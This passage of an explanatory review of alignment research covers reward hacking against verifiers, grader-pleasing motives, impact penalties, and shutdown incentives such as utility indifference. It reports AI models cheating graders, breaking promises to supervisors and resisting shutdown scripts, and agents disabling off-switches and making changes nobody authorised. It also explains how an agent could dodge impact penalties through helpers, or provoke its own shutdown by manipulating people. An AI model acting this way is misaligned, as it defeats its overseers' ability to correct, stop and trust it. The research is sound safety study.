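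The general proof has the same structure. For any division of the accepted answers into correct ones and errors, swapping the labels leaves the verifier's record unchanged. Asking the same verifier more questions therefore cannot help, and neither can adding randomness to the correction. A similar argument shows that the record cannot establish whether there are any errors, since it would be the same if every accepted answer were correct.

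This theorem also covers KL penalties, and multipliers that respond only to the verifier's verdicts. It rules out a guarantee across every possible division of the accepted answers, but a method can still succeed on a particular task. Someone who has read the shop's refund policy can tell the answers apart. Gradient regularisation, which did well in the tests by Ackermann and colleagues, relies on the more general assumption that true quality varies smoothly between similar answers. Where that assumption holds, it supplies some of the missing information.

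### Correcting with audits

Moya and colleagues supply that information with *audits*, each of which shows whether an accepted answer is correct. The obvious correction, adjusting the model to make errors found by audit less likely, can also make correct answers less likely because both depend on the same parameters. This happened at first in one of their simulations.

They solve this by removing the part of the adjustment that would change how fast acceptance grows. They assume that the verifier accepts every correct answer, so the accepted answers are all the correct ones plus the wrong ones it accepts by mistake. If the adjustment leaves the growth of acceptance unchanged, any reduction in these errors must be matched by an equal increase in correct answers.

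Suppose the verifier's reward raises errors by 3 percentage points per unit of training time and correct answers by 1, so acceptance grows by 4. With a correction that shifts 5 points from errors to correct answers, errors fall by 2 and correct answers rise by 6, while acceptance still grows by 4. A 2-point correction leaves errors growing by 1. Like any counterweight, the correction reduces errors only if it exceeds the pressure it opposes, which here is 3 points.

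If the pressure never exceeds a level D, they prove that

error share at time t ≤ e^(−λκt) × starting share + D/(4λκ) × (1 − e^(−λκt))

Here λ is the weight on the correction, and κ is a lower limit on how effectively the adjustment acts on errors. The first term shrinks as training continues, and the second approaches D/(4λκ), which the bound allows however long training runs. The 4 appears because pressure acts on the error share q through the factor q(1 − q), which is at most 1/4.

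With λκ = 5, the residue is 0.05 at D = 1 and 0.10 at D = 2. If errors start at 30% of accepted answers and D is 1, the bound falls to about 5.2% after one unit of time. Keeping the residue at 0.05 when D doubles requires doubling λκ. At D = 20 the residue is 1, and the bound no longer rules out any error rate. Like the fixed penalties on flattery, an audit correction with a fixed weight gives a weaker guarantee as the pressure against it increases.

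The assumption about κ is also strong, because it requires the squared size of the adjustment to stay at least proportional to the error share. In the three-answer example, the squared size shrinks with the square of the error share, so the assumption fails once errors are rare enough. The bound is therefore more useful for showing that audits can reduce a large error share than that they can eliminate the last few errors.

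The researchers tested the correction on a language model with half a billion parameters. The model had to replace each digit in a sequence according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Every prompt included a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint produced an error that the verifier accepted. They trained the model on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% accepted errors and 40% rejected answers, then ran 20 rounds of reinforcement learning.

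Without audits, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test questions, but only 2.2% were correct. Correctness reached 97.2% when the researchers audited every accepted answer, and still reached 95.2% when they audited a random quarter.

The result for partial audits is encouraging, because auditing everything would defeat the purpose of an automatic verifier. But this small model had one obvious way to cheat, which made up half of the accepted answers from the start, so even a quarter of the audits was enough to find many examples. A large model might have thousands of rare exploits, and audits provide little information for correcting exploits they never sample. With few audits, the estimated adjustment also becomes noisy, because each error found has to represent many unchecked ones.

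The audits in the experiment were also always accurate. Checking a sequence of digits is trivial, while deciding whether a 25,000-line program works might take an expert days. If the auditor also makes mistakes, training could favour answers that deceive both the verifier and the auditor. Rewarding a second AI system for auditing creates another set of incentives.

### Pessimistic reward models

A designer without reliable audits can build an opposing incentive into the reward model by making it pessimistic about answers it has little evidence for. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) starts with an ordinary reward model trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. For each prompt, a language model writes several answers, and the one the reward model scores highest is selected. Further training then lowers the selected answer's score relative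 to the scores of answers from a reference policy, while penalising the reward model for predicting people's choices less accurately.

Suppose the reward model gives 3.0 to a fluent summary that contains an invented fact and 2.0 to a typical sound one. If the data contain no comparisons involving summaries like the first, lowering its score to 1.5 does not make the predictions worse, so training lowers it. If the data showed that people often preferred such summaries, lowering the score that far would make the predictions less accurate, so the score would stay higher.

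On a standard test of summarising Reddit posts, the summaries that scored highest under the ordinary reward model beat human-written ones 32.0% of the time, compared with 39.2% for the pessimistic model. Xu and colleagues also trained a policy on the pessimistic reward with no KL penalty. The policy moved far from its starting point, and its summaries were about as good as those from leading methods, or better. In that test at least, pessimism built into the reward replaced the KL penalty as a counterweight.

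Pessimism cannot identify errors that the preference data do not reveal. It lowers the scores of unfamiliar answers whether they are good or bad, and if people consistently preferred flattery in the data, the pessimistic model will still reward it. The supporting theorem covers only policies whose behaviour the data represent well. Xu and colleagues trained the reward model against the best of a limited number of sampled answers, so a much stronger search could find overrated answers that this process missed.

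### Which of two motives training favours

A model trained with a counterweight can behave correctly for two reasons. It might be honest because its developers want honesty, or because it expects the grader, the process that scores its answers, to reward honesty. Both motives produce the same answers as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, so the training score cannot show which one the model has.

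Højmark and colleagues separated them by changing what a model believed. They trained two copies of the same model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded completing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and in the other these preferences were reversed. They then gave both copies a task that the model could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest with a supervisor. They didn't state the grader's preference in the prompt because doing so might have let a capable model recognise the test and act accordingly.

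The models came from different stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that contained no safety training. The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded task completion and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. An early version did so 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. The grader's influence also grew across a set of 14 coding tests, though unevenly. In a separate open model, training on cheating increased the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

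This pattern may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried and failed to reproduce the effect in Olmo 3, whose developers published versions from before and after this kind of training. This was a short course project, but its result is a reason not to assume that all reinforcement learning makes models side with the grader.

A model that sides with its grader will respect a counterweight only where it expects the grader to enforce it. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes a similar pattern in an Anthropic experiment, in which researchers trained a version of Claude on flawed tasks that encouraged cheating. It cheated on graded tasks but still refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet. The researchers could get it to do such things by telling it that it would be graded and making the grader visible.

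Training could come to favour a motive to please the grader over a motive to do what the developers want. Suppose the grader rewards the wrong answer on 5% of tasks. The motive to do what the developers want then earns 0.95 on average, and the motive to please the grader earns 1. Suppose also that each round of training multiplies a motive's share of the model's behaviour by its average reward, and the shares are then rescaled to add up to 1. A grader-pleasing motive that starts at 1% reaches half after about 90 rounds and 99% after about 180. Correcting half of the grader's errors would roughly double the number of rounds, but the grader-pleasing motive would still become dominant.

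Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes a "behavioral selection model" that combines the two elements of this calculation, how common a motive is at the start and how strongly training selects for it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) measures selection with the Price equation, which biologists use to relate a trait's spread to its correlation with reproductive success, and replaces reproductive success with reward. The paper tracked features inside a model during 20 steps of training on school mathematics. The sign of a feature's initial correlation with reward was associated with whether training strengthened or weakened the feature, but did not determine by how much.

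Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) sets out a mathematical framework for measuring these pressures, so that developers can find which ones make misaligned traits more common. One such pressure may come from variety in the training tasks. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to explore the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. A trick that works in only one of a hundred environments gets about a hundredth of the reinforcement, whereas working out what the grader scores highly can earn reward in all of them. In the toy model, sufficiently varied training can make reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare at the start.

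Varied training could help a good motive for the same reason. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* reports that OpenAI mixed a small share of realistic scenarios rewarding truthfulness, fairness and similar traits into a model's ordinary reinforcement learning. The model improved on 44 of 53 independent benchmarks, including tests of deception and reward hacking, and harmful prompts had less effect on it. But a model that recognised those benchmarks as tests and wanted to please its grader could also have scored better. An experiment that changed the model's beliefs about its grader, like the one by Højmark and colleagues, could show which motive the training strengthened, but the scores alone cannot.

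## Penalties for changing the world

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a system that optimises an incomplete proxy takes resources from everything the proxy omits. A designer can add penalties only for the omissions that somebody has noticed. An *impact penalty* instead discourages an agent from changing the world at all, and the task reward has to outweigh the penalty wherever the task requires a change.

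Suppose a robot must carry a box across a room quickly, and a vase stands on the shortest path. A penalty for breaking vases would not protect a lamp in the next room. A strict rule against irreversible actions would protect both, but Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, point out that it would also stop a robot from breaking eggs for an omelette. With a penalty instead of a ban, the robot could still break eggs because the reward for an omelette is large, but it would not break the vase to save a few seconds.

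Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, add a second reason. Designers often find and correct mistakes in a reward after watching the agent act, which is too late if a factory robot has already wrecked the equipment. Designers can still redirect an agent that keeps its options open, even if nobody yet knows what the corrected goal will be.

At each step, the agent receives

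task reward − β × d(current state, baseline state)

where d measures how much the two states differ and β is the weight. The designer has to choose the baseline, the measure and the weight, and a poor choice of any of them can create a new bad incentive.

### What to compare the world with

The simplest baseline is the state of the world when the agent started. This works if nothing else is changing. But suppose the agent walks past a restaurant's conveyor belt, and a customer is about to eat the sushi at the end of it. The starting state included the sushi, so the agent can reduce its penalty by taking the sushi before the customer does. Krakovna and colleagues call this *interference*.

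The *inaction baseline* is the world as it would be now if the agent had never acted. In that world the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent has no reason to take it. But this baseline can lead to *offsetting*, in which an agent collects a reward for doing something useful and then undoes it to return to the baseline.

Turner and colleagues introduced the *stepwise inaction baseline* to prevent this. It compares each action with doing nothing at that step, taking everything the agent has already done as given. A vase pushed off a roof is still intact a moment later, so the comparison also has to look ahead. The agent predicts what would happen if it acted now and then stopped, and if it did nothing from now on.

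### Measuring the difference

Krakovna and colleagues define the *reachability* of state y from state x, written R(x; y), as the expected value of γ^N, where N is the number of steps the agent needs to get from x to y and γ is a discount of at most 1. With γ = 0.9, a state two steps away has a reachability of 0.81, and a state the agent can never reach has 0.

One possible penalty is 1 minus the reachability of the baseline state. It reaches its maximum after any irreversible action, so an agent that has broken one vase can break a hundred more at no extra cost. *Relative reachability* instead averages the losses over every state s in the set of possible states S:

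d = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

Breaking more vases makes more states unreachable and so raises the penalty, but the increases shrink quickly. If each vase is either intact or broken and γ = 1, breaking the first makes half of all states unreachable and adds 0.5 to the penalty. Breaking the second removes half of the remaining states and adds 0.25, and breaking the eleventh adds only about 0.0005. If a task requires breaking ten vases, the penalty would give the agent almost no reason to avoid breaking an eleventh.

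*Attainable utility preservation*, the method of Turner and colleagues, replaces the states with a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random. Let Q_i(s, a) be the most reward the agent could expect for auxiliary goal i if it took action a in state s, and let ∅ mean doing nothing. Then

penalty(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

and the agent trains on

R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / Σ Q_i(s, ∅)

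where R is the task reward and λ is the weight. The division keeps the size of the penalty from depending on the units of the auxiliary rewards. It also makes later breakages cost more. With ten vases and one equally valuable auxiliary goal for each, breaking the first vase costs λ/10, the second λ/9 and the last λ, because the total in the denominator shrinks with each breakage.

The absolute value penalises the agent for gains in ability as well as losses, even though a more able agent could serve the corrected goal better. Turner and colleagues penalise gains because an agent that avoids being switched off keeps abilities it would otherwise have lost, and only a penalty on gains discourages this.

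### The rescued vase

Krakovna and colleagues illustrate offsetting with a vase on a conveyor belt, which will break when it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for taking it off. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the world has only three states, in which the vase is on the belt, safe or broken. If the vase is safe, the agent needs one step to put it back at the end of the belt, and it breaks one step later. With γ = 0.9, the reachabilities are:

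| Current state | To "on the belt" | To "safe" | To "broken" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.9 | 1 | 0.81 |
| Broken | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Under the inaction baseline, the vase eventually breaks because nobody rescues it. An agent that keeps the vase safe loses only quick access to the broken state, a loss of 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. Averaged over the three states, this is about 0.063. With β = 10, the penalty is 0.63 points at every step, or 9.5 points over 15 steps. The agent can stop the penalty by putting the vase back and letting it break, and it keeps the 50 points either way.

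Under the stepwise baseline, the agent loses 0.63 points once, for the rescue. After that, doing nothing leaves the vase safe, so the agent incurs no penalty for leaving it alone. Putting the vase back would break it and cut off access to the other two states. The penalty would be (0.9 + 1)/3, or 0.63, and the agent would lose 6.3 points at β = 10, so it now has an incentive to leave the vase alone, where before it had one to break it.

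Penalising gains makes the inaction baseline worse. The rescue let the agent reach two states it could not otherwise have reached, so the average difference rises from 0.063 to (0.9 + 1 + 0.19)/3, or 0.70. The agent then loses 7 points at every step until it breaks the vase.

The stepwise baseline has its own fault, because it can leave an agent with no reason to offset its effects even when offsetting is desirable. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. The wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. The agent incurs a penalty for opening the door, since it can predict the breakage. But once the door is open, doing nothing also leads to a broken vase, so the agent has no reason to close it. The paper therefore recommends comparing with inaction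 from the start.

Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, suggest a compromise in which the agent compares whole plans over a limited period. The agent would then have a reason to close a door it had just opened, but not to reverse something it did years ago that people now rely on.

### Tests in small worlds

Krakovna and colleagues first tested the penalties in *gridworlds*, simple simulations in which an agent moves between squares. They scored desirable behaviour 1 and the bad behaviour 0. Without a penalty, the agent scored 0.8 in the sushi world and 0.98 in the vase world. Badly chosen penalties lowered these scores. Relative reachability with the starting-state baseline reduced the sushi score to 0, and its discounted version with the inaction baseline reduced the vase score to 0. With the stepwise baseline, both scores were close to 1.

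For each penalty in each world, the experiments tested eight weights from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one with the best hidden score. They are good evidence about which incentives each design creates, but they don't show that anyone could find the right weight in practice, because a designer would not have the hidden score.

Turner and colleagues compared variants of their method in five gridworlds, using 30 random auxiliary goals. The table shows which agents behaved well in each gridworld.

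| Agent | Does not wedge crate in corner | Does not hit person | Leaves off-switch working | Keeps vase safe | Does not block pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Attainable utility preservation | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Same, starting-state baseline | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Same, inaction baseline | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Same, losses only | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
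| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | yes | yes | no | no | yes |

Each change to the design caused a failure that the theory predicts. Surprisingly, random goals worked, and in one of the worlds five were enough. Turner and colleagues take this as evidence that most goals depend on the same things, so an agent that preserves its ability to pursue arbitrary goals tends to preserve its ability to pursue the right one.

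### Larger worlds

Computing reachability exactly means comparing every pair of states, which soon becomes impossible as the number of states grows. In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues trained a small neural network to estimate reachability in puzzles where an agent collects coins and can push boxes into places it cannot retrieve them from. In a three-box puzzle, which was too large for the exact method, using the estimate reduced the average number of side effects from 3 to 1.04. In the two-box version, the exact method eliminated side effects, while the estimate left an average of 0.53.

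*SafeLife* is a harder test. It is a game with billions of possible states, built on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. The paper that introduced it, *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), concluded that relative reachability and attainable utility preservation needed more research before they could work in worlds of this size. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli got attainable utility preservation to work in the game with a single auxiliary goal, the output of a network that compressed each view of the game into one number. The agent earned reward for creating or removing certain cells, and damage to green patterns, which did not affect its reward, counted as a side effect.

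The results varied by task. In the most chaotic one, where new cells kept appearing at random, the penalised agent caused 39% of the side effects that an agent with no penalty did and earned 111% of the reward. In an easier building task, it caused 28% of the side effects and also earned more reward. The penalty worked less well in a task with more green cells to avoid, where the agent caused 63% of the side effects and earned less reward. In a removal task, the penalty prevented only about a quarter of the side effects.

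A cruder penalty, on every cell that differed from its starting state, prevented more damage in two of the static tasks but reduced the agent's reward. In the chaotic task, the agent with this penalty usually got no reward. The researchers tested all of these agents in the worlds where they had trained, usually eight per task. Side effects tended to increase when the researchers used more worlds, so the figures probably overstate how well the method works.

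### Side effects of language-model agents

Some later work keeps the original design. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025), for example, uses the stepwise baseline and penalises only losses. For language-model agents, recent research has focused on measuring side effects and on rules that limit what an agent may do.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. A program checked every change an agent made against a list of what the user had authorised. In one task, the user asked for a reply to a client's complaint. Four of the models sent the reply and also commented on a linked internal ticket, which nobody had asked them to do.

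Agents made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. The rate ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus, although both usually completed the task. Many of these cases followed ambiguous requests that the agent should have clarified first. On clear requests, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorised change.

The researchers then told three models to stop and ask before changing anything the user had not named or sending anything outside the organisation. On a harder subset of tasks, this reduced unauthorised changes by 52% to 71%, but it also lowered the share of goals achieved by 13 to 17 percentage points. GPT-5.4 made unauthorised changes in 5.2% of runs, down from 18.3%, and its success rate fell from 95.7% to 79.1%. Like a heavier weight on an impact penalty, the instruction prevents harm partly by making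 the agent do less.

This approach measures permission instead of impact. It avoids the problem of choosing a baseline, but someone must write down what each task allows, and people do not always agree about that. Three people independently reviewed 106 of the changes, and for 28 there was no majority for either "authorised" or "unauthorised".

Other safeguards focus on whether an action can be undone. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes a common standard that lets developers label a tool as destructive, though agents are free to ignore the label. It also describes POLAR, a system that blocks actions that are hard to reverse. A rule based only on reversibility would have the same weakness as the simplest reachability penalty. Sending a routine email and deleting a customer database are both irreversible, so the rule would also have to consider the size of the effect.

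### The subagent objection

Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation both measure what the agent itself can do. Stuart Armstrong argued in 2020 that an agent could therefore avoid a penalty for gaining abilities by building a helper that has them instead. Naiff and Goel summarise his argument in their review.

Suppose an agent has five auxiliary goals, each with an attainable value of 0.5. Taking control of a company's servers would raise each value to 0.9, so the penalty would be 5 × 0.4 = 2 before scaling. The agent could instead write a second program that takes control of the servers, pursues the agent's task and ignores the agent's further instructions. The company would still lose its servers, but the penalty would be close to zero because the agent's attainable values would stay at 0.5.

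The trick requires a helper that the agent does not control, since otherwise the helper's abilities would count as the agent's own. Creating the helper must also leave the agent's abilities roughly unchanged. Armstrong concluded that these conditions are easy to meet. The agent may not need to build a helper, because it could persuade a person to act for it.

A penalty on losing ability is much harder to avoid this way. If the helper smashes a vase, the agent can't use it either, so the penalty applies whichever of them smashed it. One reply to the objection is therefore to penalise only losses, as relative reachability does. But the agent can then gain power without penalty, and power weakens the penalty on losses. For example, an agent that can quickly make a new vase loses almost no ability by breaking the old one.

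Another reply is to measure the world instead of the agent's abilities. Armstrong and Levinstein proposed describing the world with billions of facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing price of the Shanghai stock exchange, and penalising the agent if its predictions for them differ from the baseline. The agent cannot avoid this penalty by using a helper, because a change in the air pressure counts no matter who causes it.

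It is difficult to decide which facts an impact measure should count. Naiff and Goel cite Armstrong's example of an AI whose actions shift the Earth's motion very slightly, which over a billion years moves the planets far from where they would have been. Measured by the mass displaced, killing every human would be trivial in comparison. A useful measure therefore has to reflect what people care about, which is part of what impact penalties were meant to avoid specifying. Naiff and Goel argue that this is still easier than specifying human values in full, because people with opposite values can agree that invading a country is a large change.

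In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner presents his method as a way to reduce an agent's impact and says he has no approach that reliably prevents agents from seeking power. This modest assessment seems right, because the subagent objection is serious for an agent capable enough to look for ways around its penalty but matters much less for a robot that might knock over a vase by accident.

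### What the agent must be able to predict

Every baseline except the starting state describes a world that never happened, so the agent has to predict it. In the five-gridworld comparison, most of the agents planned with perfect models of their environments. An agent using a version of attainable utility preservation without such a model disabled the off-switch, because the effect of doing so came too late for the agent to register.

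No real agent has a perfect model, and ignorance can lower the penalty. An agent that does not know a chemical is poisonous predicts little impact from pouring it into a river. Naiff and Goel raise two further problems. What counts as low impact may drift from human judgement as the agent learns more and describes the world in new terms. The agent also has an incentive to distort its model to make its plans appear harmless. They found little research on either problem.

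The penalty also assumes that doing nothing is acceptable. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. Measured against a crash, spilling coffee on the seats counts as no impact. A better baseline would be to keep following the road, but a designer would need to find such a default for every kind of task.

### The choice of weight

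Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a penalty weight so high that the agent does nothing, then lowering it until the agent becomes useful. Naiff and Goel note that this works only if some range of weights makes the agent both safe and useful, and if the designers can tell when they have left that range. Designers might not notice harm that takes years to appear, even if the agent could predict it.

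The usable range of penalty weights also differs between worlds. In the gridworlds, a weight of 0.67 worked well, but the agent never reached its goal at weights above 1. In SafeLife, the standard weight rose to 0.1 during training. A final weight of 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and higher weights stopped it moving.

The scaled formula also limits how much restraint a given weight can provide. If an action destroys the agent's ability to pursue every auxiliary goal, its penalty before scaling equals the total ability the agent would have kept by doing nothing. Scaling divides the penalty by that same total, which gives 1, so the agent loses λ points. With λ = 0.67, such an action would be worthwhile for any gain in task reward above 0.67. In the gridworlds, the task reward was 1 and finishing the task ended the episode, which removed every option, so the agent finished only if 1 − λ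 was positive. If stronger optimisation finds a plan worth 100 points, the penalty no longer matters unless the designer has also capped the task reward, as Armstrong and Levinstein proposed.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust the penalty's weight while a language-model agent is working. They replace the auxiliary goals with scores from several overseers, such as smaller models, and penalise actions whose scores differ from those of a cautious default. The weight rises after a harmful outcome and falls slightly after a safe one, like the multipliers used in training. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run rate of harmful outcomes does not exceed a chosen target, provided a high enough weight makes the agent safe. Someone must still detect each harmful outcome, and the weight rises only afterwards. A limit on the average rate is therefore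 useful for faulty code edits, but much less useful for irreversible harm.

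## A goal of being shut down

An off-switch lets people stop an agent that makes a mistake no penalty covers, as long as the agent doesn't interfere with the switch. In gridworld experiments by Turner and colleagues, an agent trained without an impact penalty disabled its off-switch, although its reward had no term for staying on. Several researchers have therefore looked for a goal that would make shutdown at least as attractive to an agent as continuing to run.

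### Why most goals favour staying on

Suppose a robot earns 10 points for fetching a cup of coffee, and there is a 20% chance that somebody will switch it off on the way. Its expected score is 8. Disabling the switch raises this to 10, so a robot that maximises its expected score will disable the switch whenever doing so loses it fewer than 2 points. It will do this even if it has no fear of death and no separate goal of survival. The computer scientist Stuart Russell summarises this as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The same reasoning applies to a robot whose goal is to cure cancer.

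Krakovna and Kramár (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, give a more general argument about an agent in a situation unlike any it met in training. Many goals fit its training equally well but favour different actions in the new situation. If one of these goals favours shutting down, swapping its reward for being off with its reward for a state the agent could keep returning to produces another goal that fits the training just as well. A patient enough agent with this new goal avoids shutdown. With n such states, each goal that favours shutdown has n counterparts that favour avoiding it, so n/(n + 1) of the goals lead to avoiding shutdown, or 90% with nine states.

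This share is a prediction only if training is equally likely to produce any of these goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that it isn't, because models apply what they learn to new cases. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is also unlikely to steal an albino one. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects to an earlier theorem by Turner and others on related grounds, arguing that what happens under most variations of an agent's values reveals little about how the agent will behave.

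In a study by Schlatter and colleagues, reviewed by Thorstad, thirteen models worked through a list of mathematics problems. Partway through, the models learned that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When researchers at Google DeepMind then told three models exactly how to comply, the resistance disappeared. The models were probably trying to finish their task and had no lasting goal of survival. But the coffee robot has no such goal either, and its designer would still need to give it an opposing incentive.

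### A payment for shutdown

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) sets out what a shutdown incentive should achieve. The agent should shut down when people press a button, and should neither prevent the press nor cause it. Any new agents it builds should obey the button too. The original agent should otherwise pursue its normal goal.

One obvious way to offset an agent's incentive to block its shutdown button is to give it a fixed reward for shutting down when the button is pressed. Suppose carrying on is worth 10 points and the chance of a press is 50%. With a reward of 9 points, the agent expects 9.5 if it does nothing and 10 if it blocks the button, so it will give up as much as half a point to block it. With a reward of 11, it expects 10.5 if it does nothing and 11 if it gets people to press the button. An agent that can't reach the button itself might then do harm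 on purpose so that people press it.

The reward does not have to be exactly 10 if the agent loses points by interfering with the button. Suppose blocking the button or forcing a press always works but loses the agent 0.2 points. Any reward between 9.6 and 10.4 then gives the agent no reason to interfere. If a more capable agent loses only 0.02 points by interfering, the safe range shrinks to between 9.96 and 10.04.

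The right reward for shutting down also depends on how many points the agent expects to earn by continuing. If the reward is 10 points, an agent that learns to earn 12 by continuing will resist shutdown, and one whose expected earnings fall to 7 will seek it. A fixed reward for shutdown therefore fails when the drive to continue grows or shrinks, whereas a fixed penalty on flattery fails when the drive to flatter grows.

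### Recalculating the payment

*Utility indifference*, an idea that Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2010, adjusts the payment to match the agent's prospects. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, U_N is the agent's score on its normal goal and U_S is its score for shutting down properly. The agent receives

U_N if nobody presses the button

U_S + f(a) if somebody does

where a is the action the agent takes before it learns whether there will be a press. The correction is

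f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a]

and E stands for the expected value.

Suppose the agent expects 10 points from carrying on and 3 from shutting down properly. The correction is then 7, and both outcomes are worth 10. If the agent learns to earn 12, the correction rises to 9 and both are worth 12. The correction is calculated from the agent's own forecast, so it rises as the drive does, whereas a multiplier rises only after training has measured a violation. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent will not give up any of its expected normal score to change the chance that the button is pressed. Once the button is pressed, the agent can no longer affect the correction, so its best choice is to shut down properly.

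A stronger drive therefore cannot upset the balance. But an indifferent agent also has no reason to keep the button working. Suppose it is writing control software for heavy machinery. Making the machines halt when people press the button takes a little extra work, so carrying on is worth 10 points with this feature and 10.01 without it. If people press the button and the machines keep going, U_S is −1,000. The correction fully cancels this loss, so the agent compares 10 with 10.01 and leaves the feature out.

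A second fault comes from the condition "no press" in the formula. Suppose the agent will earn 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it waits, it expects 5. It could instead build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only if the coin landed heads, so the formula values this plan at 10, and the agent builds the arm. In effect, the agent plans as if the button can't be pressed, so it treats a commitment to press it after bad luck as a way of preventing bad luck. An agent that couldn't reach the button might commit itself to destructive acts after every disappointment, to make people press it. Soares and colleagues think a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might fix this fault, but they consider the first fault harder to fix.

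*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how little it takes to make an indifferent agent avoid its shutdown button. In its example, a simple game, an AI system has a 10% chance of containing a programming error that reverses a sign in its reward. Half of the faulty systems do damage worth −50 unless somebody stops them, which lowers the average result by 2.5 points. The best possible result is 2, so the average would be −0.6 even if every other system achieved it.

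Carey then gives the system a reward for shutting down equal to what it would expect from carrying on once it reaches the button. If a route around the button is slightly worse for the system, it goes past the button, people switch it off and the damage never happens. If the route around is slightly better, perhaps because the system can reuse the button's hardware, it takes that route and does the damage. Exact indifference at every moment wouldn't solve this, because the system would have no basis for choosing between its options. If a person broke the ties, they would be making all the decisions, which defeats the purpose of an autonomous system.

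Soares and colleagues are sceptical of opposed incentives in general, and compare them to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster design that burns the bread. An agent penalised for deceiving people still has a reason to look for deceptions that the penalty's definition misses, and they consider a system that searches for them dangerous even if it is likely to fail. The chatbot that replaced false claims with vague reassurance is a mild case of what they fear. Indifference is meant to remove the reason to search, but as the building-site example shows, it also removes the agent's reason to protect the button.

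### Shutdown as the only goal

A designer could avoid the balancing problem by giving the agent being shut down as its only final goal. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, explored this idea with AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent that no computer could run. AIXI's probabilities for what it will observe next can add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the probability that the agent dies, since a dead agent observes nothing. They prove that such an agent behaves as if death brought a reward of 0 at every later step.

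Because death always has a reward of 0, the agent's behaviour depends on whether its other rewards are positive or negative. If they lie between 0 and 1, death is the worst outcome, and an agent that knows how its environment works will avoid certain death. If the designer subtracts 1 from each of these rewards, death becomes the best outcome and the agent seeks it. Subtracting the same amount from every reward normally makes no difference to an agent of this kind, but here the reward for death stays at 0.

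Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a tripwire. An agent would destroy itself once it was competent enough to do so, instead of improving itself further until it was a threat. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent is a hazard too, because its designers must give it a reasonably safe way to die.

Another of their results could weaken the tripwire. AIXI grows more confident of surviving the longer it lives, because it can never observe its own death. Suppose it starts out giving equal odds to a safe world and one with a 10% risk of death at each step. After surviving 20 steps, it gives the risky world a probability of about 11%, even if that is the world it is in. An agent trying to die could make the same mistake and abandon a method that has a 10% chance of working on each try.

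In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose AI systems whose only final goal is to be shut down, in surroundings that make this difficult. A system could earn access to its shutdown button by completing tasks for people. Designers would also provide a shortcut that requires a dangerous ability. For example, they could lock the button in a safe that only a skilled hacker could open. A system that learned to hack would open the safe and switch itself off, which would show people that it could hack.

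They argue that shutdown is easier to define than human welfare, since it could be defined, for example, as computing use below some threshold. A goal of shutting down also gives a system less reason to keep taking precautions, such as seizing a second factory to be surer of making enough paperclips, because a system that has shut down can do nothing more. But a system could still learn the wrong version of the goal. If training rewards it for pressing a shutdown button, it might come to value the press itself and disable the shutdown mechanism so that it can press again. A system that counted all its copies as part of itself might try to destroy the world to make sure none survived.

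The main objection, which Soares and colleagues raised in 2015, is that an agent with this goal would manipulate people into shutting it down. People switch off systems that misbehave, so misbehaving may be the quickest way to reach the goal.

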